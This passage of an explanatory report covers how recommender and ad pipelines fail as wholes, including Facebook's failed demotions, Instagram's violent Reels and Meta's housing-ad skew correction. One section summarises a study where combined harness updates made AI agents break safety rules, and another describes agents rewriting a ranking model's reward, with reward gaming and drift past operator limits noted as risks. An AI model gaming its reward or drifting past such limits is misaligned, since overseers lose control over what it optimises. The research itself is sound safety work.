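A merged model also changes which tests are possible. Google's researchers could add a fairness penalty to each of three models because each had its own score. OneRec's generator has no separate click or like model to audit, so a team would have to test the reward model or the final recommendations. Testing the final recommendations comes closer to what users experience but makes the cause of a failure harder to find. Yandex updates Gryphon-v2 about every ten minutes, so even a test of the whole system may soon be out of date.

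None of the papers on OneRec or Gryphon-v2 appears to report the prevalence of rule-breaking content or compare groups of users. Lipkina and colleagues state that they did not evaluate artist diversity, how concentrated exposure became or long-term effects. Both companies had already run live experiments, so they could have labelled a random sample of what the test and control groups saw, as Meta does to estimate prevalence, and compared the new model with the old chain.

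## Updates to one component that make the whole worse

Companies constantly retrain and replace the models in their pipelines, so a pipeline that passed its tests may later fail them. An update can cause this even if it improves the updated component. A pipeline can also get worse when nobody changes it on purpose, because each model keeps learning from data that the other models helped produce.

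Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) summed up the problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". One of their examples is correcting a miscalibrated model. Suppose a model predicts half as many likes as posts really get, and staff compensate by giving likes a weight of 8 instead of 4. If another team then corrects the model, its predictions double and likes count for twice as much as intended. The ranking gets worse, even though the model is more accurate, until somebody changes the weight back. Sculley and colleagues suggest that teams keep using a frozen copy of another model's output until they have checked the new version, although the copy may go out of date.

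### When retraining does not help

Changing the weight back would repair that ranking. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, describe updates that do damage even after engineers retrain everything that depends on the updated model. They call an update a self-defeating improvement if it lowers one model's test error but raises the error of a downstream model, which uses the first model's output.

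In one of their illustrations, an upstream model predicts a position on a plane for each example, and a downstream classifier separates two classes with a straight line. A simplified version has three posts:

| Post | True position | Old prediction | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Banned | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Acceptable | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

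The old model puts the banned post too high, so a horizontal line at 0.5 separates it from the others. The new model makes no errors, but it places all three posts on a straight line with the banned one in the middle. No straight line can separate the banned post from both neighbours, so the retrained classifier classifies at most two of the three correctly.

A classifier that could draw curves would solve this by drawing a small circle around the banned post. But a more flexible classifier needs more data. A straight line on a plane has three coefficients, while a quadratic curve, such as a circle or a parabola, has six. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a quadratic classifier trained on only six examples. After the upstream model improves, the best curve is more complicated, and six examples are no longer enough to fit it.

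Improving one model in a ranking pipeline could make the whole pipeline worse. Instagram's light first-stage ranker learns to predict the choices of a heavier one. If the heavier ranker improves by learning subtler patterns, the lighter one may be too simple to learn them, or may need more examples than it gets.

An update can also remove information that the pipeline relies on. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of post, and only kind 1 breaks the rules. One classifier flags kinds 1 and 2, and another flags kinds 1, 3 and 4. A pipeline that removes only the posts that both flag makes no mistakes. On its own, the second classifier is right about only half of all posts. If retraining leads it to flag the same posts as the first, its accuracy rises to 75%, but the pipeline's falls from 100% to 75%.

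### An experiment with a driving system

Wu and colleagues tested a system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of camera images. One model estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right images, and the system converts this into distance. Separate detectors then use the result to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the disparity model with one that had a lower average error (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors. They tried two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, and scored them by average precision, for which higher is better:

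| Detector | Old disparity model | Better disparity model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four scores fell, and the fourth hardly changed. When the researchers scored the same detectors on a view from above, all four did worse.

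The new model probably made the whole system worse on cars because it improved only on objects within 20 metres, and most of the cars were farther away. Its error was about 1.2 at every distance, while the old model's was 1.32 within 20 metres and about 1.1 beyond that.

This can't explain the result for pedestrians, because the test included only those within 20 metres. Wu and colleagues suspected that the detectors had trouble learning from distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When they removed those pedestrians from the training data, the better disparity model raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.10 to 46.14. Point-RCNN only returned to about its original score, but Frustum PointNet exceeded its own.

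The detectors did far better with true disparities, so a large enough upstream improvement did help them. The update that failed had reduced the average error by only about 5%. The experiment measured only accuracy, so Wu and colleagues leave open whether making an upstream model fairer can make a downstream one less fair.

### Three updates that are unsafe only together

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested safety directly, but in AI agents rather than ranking systems. An agent's harness is the software around its language model, including its memory, instructions and tools. Some harnesses now update themselves from experience. The researchers looked for updates that were harmless separately but unsafe together, and designed none of them as attacks.

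To test a set of three updates, the researchers ran the agent in eight configurations: with no updates, with each update alone, with each pair, and with all three. A set was eligible only if the agent behaved safely and still did its task in all of the first seven. If the agent then broke a safety rule with all three updates, the researchers counted a three-way failure.

| Test collection | Sets of three | Eligible | Three-way failures |
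|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 540 | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 681 | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

A team that tested every update and every pair would have approved all 18 of these sets. A similar test of pairs, which also used a third collection, found 43 failures among 1,411 eligible pairs.

These percentages do not estimate how often such failures happen in real use, and Zhang and colleagues did not intend them to. The AgentDojo cases all come from variants of one banking task and a pool of 11 updates, so the 15 failures may reflect just a few underlying problems.

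Each new update doubles the number of combinations, so ten updates have 1,024. A company that releases updates one after another can test the complete system after each release instead of testing every combination. But an unsafe interaction may appear only when a request uses all the relevant updates, and the test may not include such a request.

### Models that learn from each other's results

A model can also change when its own team hasn't changed anything. A click model learns from logs of what users saw and clicked, and what they saw depended on retrieval, the other models, the serving weights and the policy filters. A change to any of these alters the data that all the models will train on next.

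Improving a filter could make the ranker worse at demoting the banned posts that the filter misses. Suppose a filter that caught 90% of banned posts now catches 99%. Users see about a tenth as many banned posts, so the ranker gets about a tenth as many examples of how people react to them. Suppose also that people would click "see less" on 5% of these posts, but the ranker has too few examples and predicts the average rate of 1%. A weight of −10 on that prediction then subtracts only 0.10 from their scores instead of 0.50, so the posts that the filter still misses move up the ranking. The prevalence of banned posts would probably still fall, but by less than the filter's test results suggest.

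An experiment on a large commercial recommender provides some evidence of this kind of influence. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, analysed the experiment, which boosted recently published content in some countries but not others. The algorithms for all the countries trained on shared data. Among the countries without the boost, engagement with recent content was higher in those whose users had similar tastes to users in the boosted countries. The researchers think the algorithm had learned from the boosted countries which new items to recommend elsewhere. This is only a correlation, and they acknowledge that it isn't rigorous proof.

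Shared data also makes it harder to test a whole pipeline. An A/B test compares users given the new version with users who still have the old one. If both versions learn from the same logs, the old version changes too, so the comparison no longer shows what would happen if everyone had the new version. In some of Brennan and colleagues' simulations, sharing data exaggerated nearly tenfold how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations.

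In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in ad auctions. In a simulation, they trained one copy of a bidding model on its own logs and another on those logs plus a different model's. They compared both with a reference version that had handled all the traffic itself. The copy with the extra data strayed about eight times as far from the reference in its choice of ads as the other copy did.

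A live test for one advertiser gave less clear results. The average cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 for the reference, 9.73 for the copy trained on both models' logs, and 10.74 for the copy trained only on its own logs, so the other model's data can't fully explain the drop. The comparison stage lasted three days, and the margins of error were wide.

Repeated training can also narrow what people see. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulated a shop and found that retraining recommenders on customers' purchases generally concentrated sales on fewer products. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of research on such feedback loops, notes that a test on fixed data can detect existing bias but not how the loop amplifies it.

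### Objective drift

Over time, these changes can alter what a pipeline effectively optimises, whether or not anyone intended it. This is called objective drift, and it can happen even if every model stays accurate and the serving weights don't change.

Suppose a design team moves the "see less" button into a menu, and users press it only a quarter as often. They dislike the same posts as before. The prediction model retrains on the new clicks and correctly learns the lower rate. Posts A and B, the pair that introduced serving weights, show the effect. With the same weights as before (1 on clicks, 4 on likes and −10 on "see less"), they now score as follows:

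| | P(click) | P(like) | P(see less), before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 → 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Post B | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 → 0.0025 | 0.12 | 0.195 |

After the change, post A replaces post B in first place. This has the same effect as cutting the weight on "see less" from −10 to −2.5, though nobody decided to count users' dislikes less.

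Settings can also go out of date while the goal stays the same. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a video service at Meta in which several retrieval sources together supply a fixed number of candidates. Engineers typically set each source's share by hand and seldom revise it, although the best division changes with the content, the users and the other models. The researchers had a language model adjust the shares every three days, using the measured results of its earlier decisions. Engagement rose with no increase in serving cost.

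Such a system keeps the pipeline close to the best setting for the goal its operators choose, which here was engagement. It would not keep prevalence or differences between groups steady unless the operators added them as constraints. Azhar and colleagues plan to gradually replace human supervision with automatic checks, including safety constraints.

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at YouTube that rewrite parts of a ranking model, including the reward it learns to maximise, and choose which versions to test on live users. The researchers warn that a model may score better on a badly defined reward while leaving users less satisfied. The agents' instructions therefore include limits, for example that one measure may not rise by more than 1%.

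A limit of this kind works only if the company compares every new version with the same fixed starting point. If it compares each version only with the previous one, ten launches that each raise a measure of harm by 1% will all pass, but together they will raise it by about 10.5%. People may also still decide what launches. In the system that *AutoLR* (2026) describes, agents develop and test changes to a ranking model, but engineers decide which changes go to live tests and then to all users.

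### Instagram's thousand models

Instagram had more than 1,000 models in May 2025, when Meta described how its engineers manage them. Some are experiments that serve only a small share of users. Previously, an engineer who got an alert about a faulty model often had to ask its owner what it did and whether they could safely switch it off. Meta now keeps a registry of each model's purpose and its importance on a five-level scale.

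Meta also automated launches. Engineers used to spend about two days working out how much traffic a new model could handle. A tool now measures this by replaying recorded traffic to the model, estimates the computing resources the model needs and gradually moves users over. Launches rose from a few a week to more than ten.

Meta's stability check combines calibration with normalised entropy, which compares a model's error with that of a simple rule that always predicts the average rate:

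normalised entropy = model's average error ÷ average error of always predicting the observed rate

(The error here is log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily.) A value of 1 means the model is no better than the simple rule, and lower values are better. Stability alerts have helped teams find problems they had missed.

Most of these measures concern single models:

| Measure | What it covers |
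|---|---|
| Calibration and normalised entropy | One prediction by one model |
| Stability | All the predictions of one model |
| Importance level | How much a model matters to the business |
| Load test | How much traffic one model can handle |
| Time spent in the app | The combined effect of the pipeline on use |

Meta says that the stability results give a simple picture of the health of a whole product, such as Stories, but each result covers a single model. Time spent in the app does depend on the entire pipeline, and Meta mentions it when discussing whether a new model is worth the computing power it uses. But this metric measures engagement, and a feed with more rule-breaking posts could keep people in the app for longer.

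The "see less" example shows how responding to a stability alert could even complete the drift. Just after the button moves, the model predicts four times as many clicks on it as users make, so its calibration ratio jumps to 4 and triggers an alert. Engineers retrain the model, which lowers its predictions. The ratio returns to 1 and the alert stops, but the lower predictions also put post A first. Stability checks could also miss a failure to apply demotions, like Facebook's in 2021 and 2022, because the models' predictions might all remain accurate.

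Prevalence, which Meta measures separately, does describe what users see. Meta publishes it quarterly but may calculate it more often internally. Ten launches a week is about 130 a quarter, so engineers could not tell from a rise in the published figure alone which launch to reverse.

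## Facebook's failed demotions of 2021 and 2022

In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Many of the posts came from accounts that had repeatedly shared misinformation. Outside fact-checkers had reviewed these posts, and Facebook should have demoted them, but the News Feed kept distributing them. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), which draws on a leaked internal report, says that views of the repeat offenders rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks but returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

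The News Feed also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. Facebook had just promised to stop recommending Russian state media because of the invasion of Ukraine. According to the internal documents, the fault began in 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021.

The internal report estimated that the failure exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". This doesn't mean that half of what people saw was harmful, and The Verge doesn't report how many of those views included a post that should have ranked lower.

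Meta confirmed the incident but disputed its importance. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, said the company had detected "inconsistencies in downranking" on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics. He blamed a software bug, which he said had no meaningful long-term effect on those metrics and did not affect content that qualified for deletion. The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022) quotes him saying the original story "vastly overstated what this bug was". He also argued that very few posts are eligible for demotion at all, though Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, points out that he offered no data for this.

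The 30% figure and Meta's reply can both be true. If posts that qualify for demotion normally make up 0.5% of views, a 30% rise takes them to 0.65%, which hardly changes an average across the whole feed. But the extra views may go mostly to people who follow the accounts that post this content, and an effect that is not "long-term" can still last for months.

Failed demotions alone could explain a 30% rise, so the figure does not show that Facebook actively promoted the posts, although some headlines suggested it had. If demotion normally halves a post's views, losing it would double them, and a 30% rise would fit a fault that affected about 30% of the posts. The effect of a demotion is unknown because Facebook keeps such details private. Press Gazette noted, when the company published its demotion guidelines, that it had told reporters this was "for adversarial reasons".

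### How a demoted post can stay on top

Because a demotion multiplies a post's ranking score by a number below 1, a post with 1,000 points still beats one with 400 after losing half its score. In general, a demoted post drops below a rival only if

original score × multiplier < rival's score

Halving a post's score moves it below its rivals only if it scored less than twice as much as they did. A 90% cut works on posts that scored up to ten times as much.

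In October 2021, at most a few weeks after the engineers first saw the surge, The Washington Post reported that some Facebook posts scored far too high for demotions to work. Its report drew on documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the average post scored a few hundred points, scores had no upper limit, and demotions cut them by 50% to 90%. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising the same report, also mentions scores of up to a billion. A billion-point post that loses 90% of its score still has 100 million points, so it would easily lead most feeds. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote.

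Both summaries rest on one newspaper's reading of the documents, so they do not confirm each other. The documents describe past versions of the algorithm, but they include one boost large enough to explain how a demotion could fail. Facebook gave live videos up to 600 times the weight of other posts, and reduced the limit to 60 after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A demotion would have to remove 99.8% of a video's score to cancel a 600-fold boost. Even with the lower limit, a live video that lost 90% of its score could still score six times as high as an otherwise identical photo with no penalty.

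Meta now lets people adjust how strongly their feed demotes problematic or low-quality content, so the same post may lose more of its score in one feed than in another.

### Reaction weights and predicted reshares

Facebook's own weights helped produce the high scores. In early 2018, it began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, a points system meant to encourage contact between friends and family. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the total for how the people involved were connected, such as by multiplying it by 0.3 if they were strangers. Staff had a little over a month to choose the weights, using surveys of more than 69,000 people, past experiments and their own judgement.

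An angry reaction counted as much as a love reaction. Facebook later reduced its weight, first along with the other reactions and then on its own. A news report reposted by Canal Meio quotes an internal document from December 2019 that put the angry reaction's weight at 4. Metz reports that it had fallen to 1.5 before Facebook decided in September 2020 to set it to zero.

To see what this meant for demotions, suppose Facebook expects a post to get 80 likes, 100 angry reactions and 14 substantial comments. It expects a rival post to get 400 likes and nothing else, so the rival scores 400. If Facebook halves the first post's score and everything else stays the same, the result depends on the weight of "angry":

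| Weight of "angry" | Score before demotion | Score after demotion | Ranks above the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 500 | Yes |
| 4 | 900 | 450 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 650 | 325 | No |
| 0 | 500 | 250 | No |

The demotion is equally strong in every row but fails in the first two. Staff who tested the classifier and the penalty would find no difference between the rows.

Facebook's research suggested that harmful posts benefited from these weights. An internal study in November 2019 found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on misinformation and toxic posts about politics and health than on other posts about those subjects. When Facebook set the weight of "angry" to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active on Facebook. Nieman Lab gives no figures for these declines, so it is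 hard to say whether the change did more than stronger demotions would have. Facebook kept the weight of "haha" at 1, although its researchers had found that viewers tended to find political posts with many "haha" reactions untrustworthy.

Another part of the score, "downstream MSI", raised a post if Facebook predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it, even if they were far removed from the viewer. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that early tests of reducing this boost for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, but doesn't say by how much. Facebook made the change for those posts in spring 2020. Its integrity team wanted to extend it to other subjects, but according to an internal memo, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg would not launch it if it substantially reduced MSI.

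Because the change applied only to civic and health posts, Facebook again depended on a classifier, this time to identify a post's subject. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan for countries at risk of violence, explains that the civic classifier missed many posts in those countries. The team therefore proposed removing the downstream share prediction for all posts. It planned to compare this with slowing the spread of fast-moving reshares and with demoting posts that had passed through at least two reshares. The plan, which contains no results, called for a month-long experiment on 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with 3% divided among the three changes and 1% as a control group.

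Changing a weight affects even the posts that classifiers miss, which caused the filter to fail in the earlier filter-and-ranker example. But it also affects acceptable posts. If people react angrily to an accurate report of corruption, removing the weight lowers that report's ranking along with that of misinformation. The team planned to measure the effect on "essential content" as well as on inflammatory posts.

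The weights may also have increased the number of posts that needed demoting. In an internal report in April 2019, Facebook researchers recorded an estimate by one Polish party's social media team that the 2018 change had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. If other publishers did the same, a test using posts from before the change would have underestimated the problem.

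### Instagram's violent videos in February 2025

On 26 February 2025, Instagram users around the world reported that Reels, the app's feed of recommended short videos, was showing them a stream of videos of people being beaten or killed. Some of them had turned on Instagram's "sensitive content control", which should have reduced such recommendations. Meta apologised and said it had fixed an error that had caused some users to see content it should not have recommended. Duffy's *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* reports that Meta did not comment further on the cause, and BOOM's *Meta Fixes Error That Pushed Graphic Videos Into Instagram Feeds* reports that it did not disclose how many users the error affected.

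Meta disclosed less in 2025 than in 2022, when it at least confirmed that a software bug had disrupted demotions. It did not say whether the 2025 error was in retrieval, ranking, a policy filter or the link between them.

Many of the videos carried a "sensitive content" label, so Instagram had recognised them as graphic. Matthew Furman, who runs more than 40 pages of graphic videos, told CBS News that his posts from a few months earlier suddenly went viral that day, and estimated that he gained about 200,000 followers. He believed Instagram had changed its algorithm, but he had no inside knowledge of it.

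Meta says its policy is not to recommend violent content. If Instagram enforces this by excluding labelled videos from recommendations, a high score could not have overridden the exclusion, and the most likely explanation is that the exclusion stopped working. If Instagram only lowers their scores, other ranking signals could have outweighed the penalty, as they could on Facebook. In its rules, Instagram says only that sensitive posts "may not be eligible" for recommendation, which is consistent with either method.

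Classifier errors may also have contributed. CBS News examined about 40 accounts with many labelled videos and found nearly identical clips without labels. One account posted two videos of people in car crashes on the same day in April 2025, and Instagram labelled only one. CBS News also found more than 300 accounts that Instagram recommended under "suggested for you" even though it had already flagged their posts.

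### Tests that would catch each failure

In the 2021–22 incident, Facebook had correctly identified at least the repeat offenders' posts but did not apply the demotion. For the posts with extremely high scores described in the leaked documents, Facebook applied the demotion, but the rest of the score outweighed it. In both cases, the classifier could pass a test on labelled posts.

Engineers can find demotions that the system has not applied by recording every flagged post's score just before and just after the demotion step. If a post should lose half its score but enters and leaves the step with 1,000 points, the demotion has failed. Engineers would need to keep checking after launch, because Facebook's fault had no noticeable effect for about two years and then came and went. Facebook's engineers noticed the surge in October 2021, so their main difficulty was finding the cause. With these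 scores, they could have seen whether to look at the demotion step, but The Verge does not say what records they had.

The same check would miss a demotion that the rest of the score outweighs, because 1,000 points would still correctly become 500. To catch this, engineers would need to rank the same candidates with and without the penalty and count how many flagged posts drop out of the positions that users see. This resembles Google's counterfactual test of fairness fixes. Engineers should also weight each post by its views. Suppose 99 of 100 flagged posts drop out of sight, but the remaining one gets as many views as the other 99 would have had together. The demotion has then prevented only half the views.

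This simulation calculates the penalty itself, so it could give a good result while the live system applies no penalty. A live experiment that switches off demotions for a small random group would detect both failures, since either would leave little difference between that group and everyone else. But it wouldn't show which failure had occurred, and running it would mean deliberately showing some people more harmful posts.

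In 2022, Gizmodo published leaked Facebook documents. One, from 2020, explains new ways to measure the overall effectiveness of demotions. In another, an employee laments the loss of an internal tool that helped staff understand why a given post ranked where it did.

Published prevalence figures would be a poor way to detect failed demotions, because they leave out demoted posts that the rules allow. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) describes a broader idea of impact, which combines how often people see a piece of bad content with how severe each view is. A company can count all views of flagged posts every day, so a 30% rise would be easy to see.

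Posts that the classifier missed have no flags to count, so reviewers have to measure them by labeling a sample of views, as they do for prevalence, and the sample must be large. Suppose these posts rise from 0.5% to 0.65% of views. In samples of 10,000 views, reviewers would expect to find about 50 before the rise and 65 after it, a difference that could easily be chance. In samples of 100,000, they would expect about 500 and 650, a difference that would be very unlikely without a real increase.

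## Facebook's ad delivery and the attempt to correct its skew

The failed demotions concerned harmful content, while Facebook's ads raise a separate question about fairness. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed that an ad may not reach men and women, or Black and white users, in similar proportions, even when the advertiser chooses an audience without regard to sex or race. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, and some of their job ads reached audiences that were 90% male, although they had asked Facebook to show the ads to both sexes.

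Three years later, a settlement with the US Justice Department required Meta to measure who saw its housing ads and correct the imbalance. Meta monitored the final audience and adjusted bids until that audience came closer to a target, whereas Google's researchers had made a recommender fairer by fixing each model separately.

### One audience, many ads

Facebook tells advertisers the sex and region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race, so Ali and colleagues inferred race from region. North Carolina publishes the name, address and race of its registered voters, which let the researchers upload a list with only white voters from one set of regions, including Raleigh, and only Black voters from another, including Charlotte. Someone who saw the ad in the Raleigh region was therefore probably white. The researchers could not infer the race of the about 10% of the ads' audience who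 were outside both sets of regions.

For the housing ads, the researchers made a second list with the regions reversed and ran every ad on both lists. This cancels out local differences, such as more interest in cheap houses around Wilmington than around Charlotte. The ads offered cheap or luxury homes to rent or buy, and all ran at the same time with the same budget. The audience was about 51% Black for cheap houses for sale and over 72% Black for luxury rentals.

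The 72% figure alone is not evidence of skew, because a generic ad that linked to Google's home page reached a similar share of Black users. More of the Black voters on the lists may have had Facebook accounts or been online at the time. Ali and colleagues therefore counted as skew only differences between ads that ran together.

They also advertised 11 kinds of job, with five different images for each, to a single list for 24 hours. Some of the audiences differed greatly:

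| Job | Audience by sex | Audience by race |
|---|---|---|
| Lumber worker | over 90% men | over 70% white |
| Janitor | over 65% women | over 75% Black |

Ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi drivers reached an audience that was 75% Black. The researchers did not repeat the job ads with the regions reversed, so local interest in lumber work, for example, could explain part of the racial differences. This does not affect the figures for men and women, because Facebook reported sex directly.

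### Predicted response and auction price

An ad's value in the auction is the bid times the predicted action rate, plus a quality score. The ad's audience can therefore become lopsided if Facebook predicts that one group will respond more, or if other advertisers pay more to reach one group.

Suppose a lumber company and a taxi company each bid $1 for a click, and ignore the quality scores. Facebook predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click on the lumber ad, and that 2% of both will click on the taxi ad. Other advertisers compete harder for women. The best rival offer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4 cents for a man's slot, and from 0 to 8 cents for a woman's. With equal numbers of slots for each sex, the results are:

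| Ad | Value for a man | Men's slots won | Value for a woman | Women's slots won | Men in audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumber | 2 cents | 50% | 1 cent | 12.5% | 80% |
| Taxi | 2 cents | 50% | 2 cents | 25% | 67% |

The taxi ad reaches more men only because women's slots cost more. Ana missed the job ad in Dwork and Ilvento's proof for the same reason, when a household advertiser outbid the employer for her slot. Slot prices and the predictions both affect the lumber ad, and their effects can't be separated using its 80% male audience alone. But the two ads face the same rivals, so the 13-percentage-point difference between them must come from the predictions.

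The experiment by Ali and colleagues relied on the same reasoning. Their ads had the same target audience, budget, bidding strategy and timing, so other advertisers' demand for particular users could not alone explain why lumber and taxi ads reached different people. Facebook's treatment of the ads' content must have contributed.

Further tests showed that this treatment was automatic. A bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% male, and a cosmetics ad's was over 90% female. The skew was there from the start, before users had much chance to respond. When the researchers swapped the two ads' images after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, though neither sex's click rate changed significantly.

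The researchers then took images stereotypically associated with men's or women's interests and made them almost completely transparent, so that users saw a white square. Facebook delivered ads with these images much like the visible versions. When the ads targeted all adult US users, the audience was about 60% male for the "masculine" images and 45% male for the "feminine" ones. People could not tell the white squares apart, so software must have been classifying the image files.

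To test the effect of price, Ali and colleagues ran identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest. This fits the theory that women cost more to reach, so advertisers with small budgets lose the auctions for them. However, the researchers inferred the higher prices from the results rather than observing them.

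The researchers also could not see Facebook's predictions, so the tests can't show how much of the content effect came from the estimated action rate and how much from the quality score, or whether the predictions were accurate. If women really are half as likely to click on the lumber ad in the example, the model is perfectly calibrated for both sexes and would pass a component test while helping to produce an audience that is 80% male.

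### The settlement and the Variance Reduction System

In 2019, to settle several lawsuits, Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting housing, employment and credit ads by age, sex or ZIP code. Ali and colleagues pointed out that this does not change how Facebook selects who sees an ad within the target audience, and may increase the influence of that selection, because a broader audience leaves more of it to Facebook. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect which groups see an ad even without such targeting.

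The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that its housing ads violated the Fair Housing Act. The two sides settled at once. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act at the time. It also agreed to build what the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) calls a Variance Reduction System, or VRS. The system works in a loop:

1. Meta identifies the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on its platforms in the past 30 days. It weights each person by the number of ads they saw. If 100 men saw 200 ads each and 100 women saw 300 each, the target for a new ad is 40% men and 60% women.
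2. Once the ad is running, Meta counts its impressions, the times it appears on a screen, for each group. It takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surname and ZIP code. To protect privacy, it adds random noise to the counts.
3. Meta calculates the variance, which is half the sum of the differences between each group's target share and its actual share. If the target is 40% men and the ad delivers 55%, the variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. In other words, 15% of the impressions would have to move from men to women.
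4. A machine-learning module raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer. It receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's sex or race. The auction formula becomes total value = bid × VRS multiplier × estimated action rate + ad quality score.
5. Meta measures the variance again and repeats the adjustment.

Because the system responds to the audience an ad has already reached, it can correct a skew without anyone knowing whether predictions or prices caused it. But it can act only after some skewed delivery. Suppose the target is 50% men, and 80% of an ad's first 200 impressions go to men before the correction starts. If the ad ends with 1,000 impressions, the system can reduce the variance to 10% by giving men no more than 55% of the remaining 800. If the ad ends with 300, men can receive no more than 20% of the last 100. The settlement's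 targets don't cover ads with fewer than 300 impressions.

### Targets and reported results

The targets concern coverage, which is the share of housing ads whose variance is no more than 10%, or no more than 5%. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed targets that rose in three stages during that year. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked Meta's results every four months. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), its first and fifth reports:

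| Variance | First target | Result, January–April 2023 | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta exceeded every target in both periods, including the slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. But about one in seven of the larger ads went over the 10% limit for race in 2024. The targets cover only audience balance, so a scam ad could meet all of them.

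Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. The firm did only a narrow check. It recalculated the variances from totals Meta supplied and got exactly the same coverage. It also tested Meta's calculations on artificial data, but it ran no ads of its own and received no information about costs.

The test on artificial data suggests that the privacy noise usually makes Meta's results look worse than they are. Noise raised the average variance for race from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut the share of ads within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. The effect on a single ad could be much larger. When Meta processed the same data 30 times, one ad's calculated variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. VRS also uses noisy counts when it adjusts bids, so it may sometimes correct a skew that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

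### Running each ad with and without the correction

All properly declared housing ads go through VRS, so the compliance figures cannot show how those ads would have been delivered without it. For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, four researchers, including one who had worked on the 2019 study, ran each ad twice. They declared one copy as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and left the other undeclared.

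Real housing ads must carry the declaration, so the researchers used six other ads: two for education and one each for a hair product, golf, insurance and financial services. Each copy ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20. They tested each ad for race and for sex on three separate audiences, for a total of 36 pairs. They drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records and again used region to infer race.

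With VRS, the racial variance fell from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 tests, and to below 5% in 15 of them. The tests for sex are less informative because the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases without VRS.

The researchers could not see how many ads each person had received, so they had to estimate Meta's target. They used the average audience of all the ads with VRS, which was 42% Black and 58% white. This is partly circular, because the ads with VRS are bound to be close to their own average. But 43% of the people on the researchers' lists whom Meta matched to accounts were Black, which supports the estimate.

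On average, the ads with VRS also reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per 1,000 people reached. These are nearly the same finding because the budget was fixed. If $20 reaches 10% fewer people, reaching each one costs about 11% more.

The two copies of an ad went to different audiences so that they would not compete with each other, but they may therefore have faced different rival ads. Repeating the tests makes it less likely that this explains the average difference. The design also can't separate VRS from anything else Meta may do differently with ads declared as housing.

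### What an ad can do and still comply

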